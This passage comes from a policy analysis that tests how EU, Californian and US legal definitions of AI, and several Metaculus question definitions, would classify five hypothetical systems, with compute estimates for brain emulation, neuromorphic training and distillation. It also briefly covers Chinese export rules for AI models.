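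The draft also does not cover most ordinary use by foreigners. 谢 and 黄 (2026) report in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* that, according to a ministry spokesperson, offering a restricted model abroad through an app, a website or a programming interface would not count as exporting it, but installing it on a foreign customer's own computers would. A foreign company could therefore collect a restricted model's answers through the interface and distil them into its own model without receiving any of the controlled technology.

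The ministry promised to remove technologies from the list once they are no longer advanced, according to 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). It may have to do so often. Lawyers who took part in the preparations told 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to state television, that officials had kept adjusting some AI entries to new developments in the months before publication.

Comments on the draft closed on 15 November, and the ministries do not appear to have published a final version by early December. Companies must already register before they export a listed technology, a duty that took effect on 16 October. DeepSeek and MiniMax had both registered by 25 October, when Stan (2026) reported on their plans abroad in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*.

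## Five hypothetical systems tested against the definitions

Drafters wrote most of these definitions with language models on ordinary chips in mind. Each of these hypothetical systems departs from that pattern in a different way:

1. An emulation of a structural engineer's brain, which does the engineer's old job.
2. A language model that learned and runs on neuromorphic chips. It matches the best current models in every respect, including hacking, but its chips signal in spikes (brief on-or-off pulses) and perform few floating-point operations.
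3. A language model distilled from a larger one. Its own training took 3 × 10^24 FLOP. It equals the best models at hacking and trails them elsewhere.
4. A team of agents that uses 20 different neural networks. Each took 9 × 10^22 FLOP to train and is too narrow to be general-purpose. Together they can pass all the tests in Metaculus question 5121, and they hack well.
5. A deep network that took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train and forecasts the weather but does nothing else.

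In these examples, each developer sells its system in the EU and California and keeps the details private. In the table, "caught" means the system meets the definition. The column for question 4055 covers only whether the system uses deep learning, not whether it is AGI. The entries are interpretations of the texts rather than official rulings.

| System | 372: emulation | 4055: deep learning | 5121: general AI | EU AI system | EU general-purpose model | EU systemic-risk model | SB 53 frontier model | US covered frontier model |
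|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emulated engineer | Caught | Missed | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Missed | Missed |
| 2. Neuromorphic language model | Missed | Unclear | Missed | Caught | Caught | Caught | Unclear | Caught |
| 3. Distilled model | Missed | Caught | Missed | Caught | Caught | Unclear | Missed | Caught |
| 4. Agent team | Missed | Caught | Unclear | Caught | Unclear | Unclear | Missed | Unclear |
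| 5. Weather model | Missed | Caught | Missed | Unclear | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |

### The emulated engineer

Question 372 describes this system directly, and would resolve Yes if the emulation were sane, lasted, and arrived before any rival. Question 4055, on an ordinary reading, does not cover it, because the emulation's wiring comes from a scan rather than from training.

Question 5121 might also exclude the emulation. The full criteria, which Manifold reproduces, call each test "completable by at least some humans", but they don't require that any one human could complete them all. A structural engineer would probably not average 90 per cent across 57 subjects that include law and virology, so a copy of that engineer's mind could fail this test of general intelligence. But the emulation could study for the test, and at 100 times normal speed it could fit a century of study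 into a year.

It is unclear whether a brain emulation "infers", as the EU's definition of an AI system requires. The European Commission ties that word to techniques such as machine learning, and copying a brain's wiring is not machine learning. But researchers also have to tune the properties that a scan leaves out, and Zanichelli and colleagues note that newer software can do this with automatic differentiation, the same calculus that underlies backpropagation. An emulation that needed much tuning would probably count as an AI system, but one that worked straight from a very detailed scan would be less likely to.

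The same doubt applies to the EU's definition of a general-purpose model, because the Act does not define "AI model". If the emulation counts as one, its low training compute does not matter much, because a sufficiently general model qualifies even below 10^23 FLOP.

Whether it has systemic risk then depends on which capabilities count. The emulated engineer knows far less than a leading language model, but it meets the standard for an employee, and Hong found that none of six leading models did. The Act requires capabilities that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models, but doesn't specify whether a model must match them in every capability.

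SB 53 does not cover the emulation, whatever its compute, because a frontier model must first be a foundation model, "trained on a broad data set", and no developer trained the emulation that way. The US cyber test does not cover it either, because structural engineers are not usually good at hacking, though an emulated security expert would be a harder case.

### How much computation an emulation needs

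If a developer copies the emulation from a scan, its training compute may be close to zero. The engineer's brain learned for decades, but not on a computer. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer who starts from another model's weights must count the compute that trained them, while one who distils a larger model need not count the larger model's training. A scan resembles the first case more closely, since it copies the connections themselves. But the law counts floating-point operations, which a living brain does not perform.

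Running the emulation would require replicating a human brain's relevant activity. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* collects estimates of the computing power this would take, which range from 10^12 to 10^28 operations per second. Three of them come from a 2008 study by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, who estimated the requirement at different levels of detail. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses a lower figure, 10^16, which it gets by counting events at synapses (the junctions between neurons) as floating-point operations. It presents the figure as a rough unit of comparison, not as enough to reproduce a mind.

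The legal thresholds count total operations, so dividing a threshold by one of these rates gives the length of brain activity a computer could simulate before reaching the threshold.

| What the model reproduces | Operations per second | Time to reach 10^25 | Time to reach 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events at synapses | 10^16 | 32 years | 317 years |
| Spiking neurons | 10^18 | 4 months | 3 years |
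| Detailed electrical activity of neurons | 10^22 | 17 minutes | 3 hours |
| Chemical metabolism as well | 10^25 | 1 second | 10 seconds |

Ordinary use of the emulation does not count towards a training threshold, but tuning does, and a developer has to run the emulation to tune it. At 10^22 operations per simulated second, three hours of simulated activity would pass a threshold of 10^26 operations. At 10^16, a developer could tune the emulation for a simulated lifetime and stay below that threshold.

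Running an emulation is also hard to separate from training it, because a brain changes its connections as it works. Operations that update parameters count towards the EU's threshold of 10^23, and an emulation that forms memories updates its parameters continually. The systemic-risk total covers efforts to improve a model before release, so a training course before the engineer starts work would count more clearly than experience on the job.

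Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, observed that one can get almost any energy requirement for a brain emulation by choosing a suitable number of operations per second. The same choice can put the emulation above or below a legal compute threshold.

### Counting operations on neuromorphic hardware

The neuromorphic language model's training compute is difficult to count because its developer trained it on neuromorphic chips. If the developer had trained it on graphics processors and then moved it to neuromorphic chips, the training compute could be counted as it is for any other model.

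In an ordinary neural network, each connection multiplies a signal by a weight and adds the result to a total. A spike is either present or absent, so a neuromorphic chip doesn't need to multiply. It adds the connection's weight to the receiving neuron's total when a spike arrives, and otherwise performs no operation for that connection. Digital neuromorphic chips typically do these additions with whole numbers, so the natural unit for counting their computation is an integer operation.

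Suppose the model has 10^12 connections and learns from 30 trillion tokens. The chip takes 10 time steps to process each token, and 5 per cent of the connections carry a spike at each step. Suppose also that its learning rule needs two further operations for every spike a connection carries:

- Signalling: 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 operations per connection per token
- Learning: 2 × 0.5 = 1 operation per connection per token
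- Total: 1.5 × 10^12 × (3 × 10^13) = 4.5 × 10^25 integer operations

An ordinary network of the same size would need 6 × 10^12 × (3 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^26 floating-point operations.

SB 53 counts "integer or floating-point operations", as Executive Order 14110 did, so the additions would count in California. The total is below 10^26, but if 15 per cent of the connections carried spikes, it would rise to 1.35 × 10^26 and the law would apply. A developer can estimate this share in advance but can measure it only by running the model, so it is harder to predict whether the model will cross the threshold than it is for an ordinary network.

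The EU AI Act bases its presumption of systemic risk on computation "measured in floating point operations". The model's total is well above 10^25 if integer operations count and close to zero if they don't. Under the Commission's guidelines, developers should count "all operations" equally, "independently of floating-point precision". The first phrase favours including integer operations, but the second suggests that the Commission meant only floating-point numbers of different lengths. The Act defines a floating-point operation as one that involves floating-point numbers, so a literal reading excludes the spikes. A developer could exploit this gap without special hardware by training an ordinary network with integer arithmetic.

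Analogue neuromorphic chips can add signals by joining electric currents on a wire, so there are no separate operations to count. An official could estimate how many operations a digital computer would need to do the same thing, but neither law provides for such a conversion.

An alternative measure is traversed edges per second (TEPS), which counts how often signals cross connections. AI Impacts puts the human brain at roughly 2 × 10^13 to 6 × 10^14 TEPS, a much narrower range than the estimates in floating-point operations. The measure also suits large brain simulations because memory and the links between chips now limit them more than raw processing speed does, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. A law would still need a separate threshold in TEPS.

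The other EU definitions are easier to apply. The model learned from data, so it is part of an AI system, and its broad abilities make it general-purpose. It also matches the most advanced models, so it has high-impact capabilities even if its operations do not count. Under the guidelines, the extra duties apply as soon as a model meets that definition. But until the European Commission adopts benchmarks, only a compute figure triggers the duty to notify the Commission, so the developer could have all the safety duties for a systemic-risk model without having to report that the model exists.

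The model falls under the cyber test in Executive Order 14409 because it hacks as well as any other model. It does not meet the criteria of Question 5121 because, like today's leading models, it has not publicly assembled the model car.

Question 4055 is unclear because many neuromorphic systems learn by local rules, in which each connection adjusts to the activity of the neurons it joins, instead of by backpropagation. A judge would include the model if they define deep learning as training a network with many layers, but not if they think of neuromorphic AI as a rival to deep learning. An analogue version could also affect question 372, because it requires the emulation to arrive before another "digital entity" reaches human level. If the first human-level AI were analogue, a later emulation might still resolve the question as Yes.

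### Computers made of living neurons

The Australian company Cortical Labs sells the CL1, a device with lab-grown human neurons on a silicon chip. Electrodes stimulate the neurons and record their responses. In 2022 the company's researchers reported that about 800,000 neurons in an earlier device had learned to play a simple version of the video game *Pong*. The device sent the neurons a predictable signal when the paddle hit the ball and a random one when it missed.

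The EU's definition requires an AI system to be "machine-based", which the European Commission takes to cover biological or organic systems "so long as they provide computational capacity". Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on the Definition of an AI System* singled out this passage as interesting, and the National Law Review took it to include biological computing. *A closer look at the EU AI Act*, by the Dutch IT company Conclusion, called the interpretation far-reaching on the grounds that human brains are also largely computers, and warned that brain implants could make it hard to tell where AI ends.

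A device like the CL1 is probably machine-based, since it processes signals and cannot work without its chip and software. It may also meet the requirement to infer, because learning from feedback resembles reinforcement learning. A person doing mental arithmetic is not an AI system, because the Act covers only systems "designed to operate" with some autonomy, and nobody designed the person. A brain implant is harder to classify, but one could treat its electronics as the AI system and the brain as its user.

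California's wording is broader: the text of SB 53 in AGORA covers an "engineered or machine-based system", so a culture of neurons that a company grew for computing could qualify even if a judge did not consider it a machine. The compute threshold would still exclude it, because neurons perform neither integer nor floating-point operations. A device that plays *Pong* needs no safety framework, but the threshold would also exempt a far more capable successor.

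### The distilled model

The distilled model is a general-purpose model because it writes text and took more than 10^23 FLOP to train. SB 53 does not cover it because its training compute is less than one-thirtieth of the law's threshold. The cyber test includes it, since it equals the best hacking models and any threshold low enough for them would also include it. The framework that officials reportedly showed to companies would exclude it if the developer published the weights.

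Its systemic-risk status depends partly on how its developer made the training text. The European Commission counts the operations used to write private training text, even text that the developer later discards. Suppose the smaller model has 100 billion parameters and learned from 5 trillion tokens, all written by a model that uses 200 billion parameters per token:

- Training the smaller model: 6 × 10^11 × (5 × 10^12) = 3 × 10^24
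- Writing 5 trillion tokens and keeping them all: 2 × (2 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^12) = 2 × 10^24
- Writing 20 trillion tokens and keeping the best quarter: 8 × 10^24

In the first case the total is 5 × 10^24 FLOP and the presumption does not apply. In the second it is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the threshold. Training the same model on the same amount of text can therefore lead to different duties, depending on how much generated text the developer discarded. A developer that published all the generated text could leave the compute used to generate it out of the total.

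If the model is below the threshold, the developer would have to decide whether matching the best models at hacking alone counts as having high-impact capabilities. The Act's concern with public security suggests that it does, but "the most advanced models" could equally mean models that are advanced in general. The Commission could settle the matter by designating the model.

### The agent team

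The team falls below the compute thresholds even if one adds up the training compute of all 20 models. The total is 20 × (9 × 10^22) = 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Passing 10^25 would take 112 such models, and passing 10^26 would take 1,112. Running many copies of the same model adds nothing to training compute.

The EU's definition of an AI system covers the team, because a system can contain any number of models, but this matters only if somebody puts the team to a regulated use. The rules for general-purpose models apply to a "model", and each model in the team is too narrow to qualify. The Commission reads "model" broadly and requires developers to count the training of every model whose weights they merge, but it does not say how to treat models that stay separate and send each other messages. Since the Act treats a model as a component of a system, the better reading is that the team is not one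 model. However, a developer could build much the same product by putting the 20 networks inside a single mixture-of-experts model.

California partly avoids this problem by defining an AI "model" as a kind of system, so the whole team might count as one model there. The team would still fall far below the compute threshold.

Executive Order 14409 also refers to "AI models", but it does not specify whether officials should test each of the 20 models separately or test the product as an attacker would use it. If they test the models separately, officials may find nothing alarming, even though the product as a whole is skilled at hacking.

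Under the single-system clause in question 5121, the team would fail if it had one model for exams and another for car assembly. It would have a good claim to be unified if its models instead divided every task into planning, doing and checking. In December 2026, the median forecast for the question was April 2030, so its judges may have to decide such a case fairly soon.

*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) faces a similar problem in counting AI individuals, since one model can act as a hundred virtual friends. Shiller counts what users interact with instead of the hardware behind it. A law that did the same would treat a team with a single interface as one system and test what the team could do as a whole.

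### The weather model

The weather model used 20 times the compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk and twice California's threshold. It is still neither a systemic-risk model nor a frontier model, because both categories require generality. The drafters presumably intended this result, since a better weather forecast is not a catastrophic risk. Executive Order 14110 would have required a report on any model above 10^26 operations, including this one.

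It is less certain whether this network is even an AI system. It learned from data and makes predictions, which suggests that it is. The Commission's exclusion for models that approximate one part of a physics-based weather simulation probably doesn't apply, because this network produces the whole forecast itself.

### Which kind of definition misses what

The five systems are deliberately hard cases, so counting a definition's misses is not a fair way to judge it. SB 53, for instance, clearly covers none of the five, but it does cover a large language model trained in the usual way, which is what its drafters had in mind.

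Architecture-based definitions exclude powerful systems that use another design. Of the five systems, only the emulation meets the definition in question 372. The hacking model and the weather model both pass the test for deep learning in question 4055, because the test does not depend on what a system can do.

Compute-based definitions miss ability that did not come from a large training run. The engineer's skills come from a scanned brain, the distilled model's skills come from a larger model, and the team's skills come from cooperation. Training compute cannot be counted at all if the hardware does not perform the kind of operation that the law names. It is easier to avoid covering a large but harmless model, and the generality clauses exclude the weather model for this reason.

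Capability-based definitions handle unusual hardware and small models best, but they miss abilities that nobody tests. The cyber test covers the two models that are strong at hacking, but not an emulation that could replace an engineer. That emulation might also fail to meet Question 5121's definition, because its tests require wider knowledge than one person has.

The agent team poses a separate difficulty because many of the legal definitions apply to a "model", but the team's abilities come from a combination of models. Replacing a compute threshold with a capability test would not solve this unless the law also required officials to test the combination.
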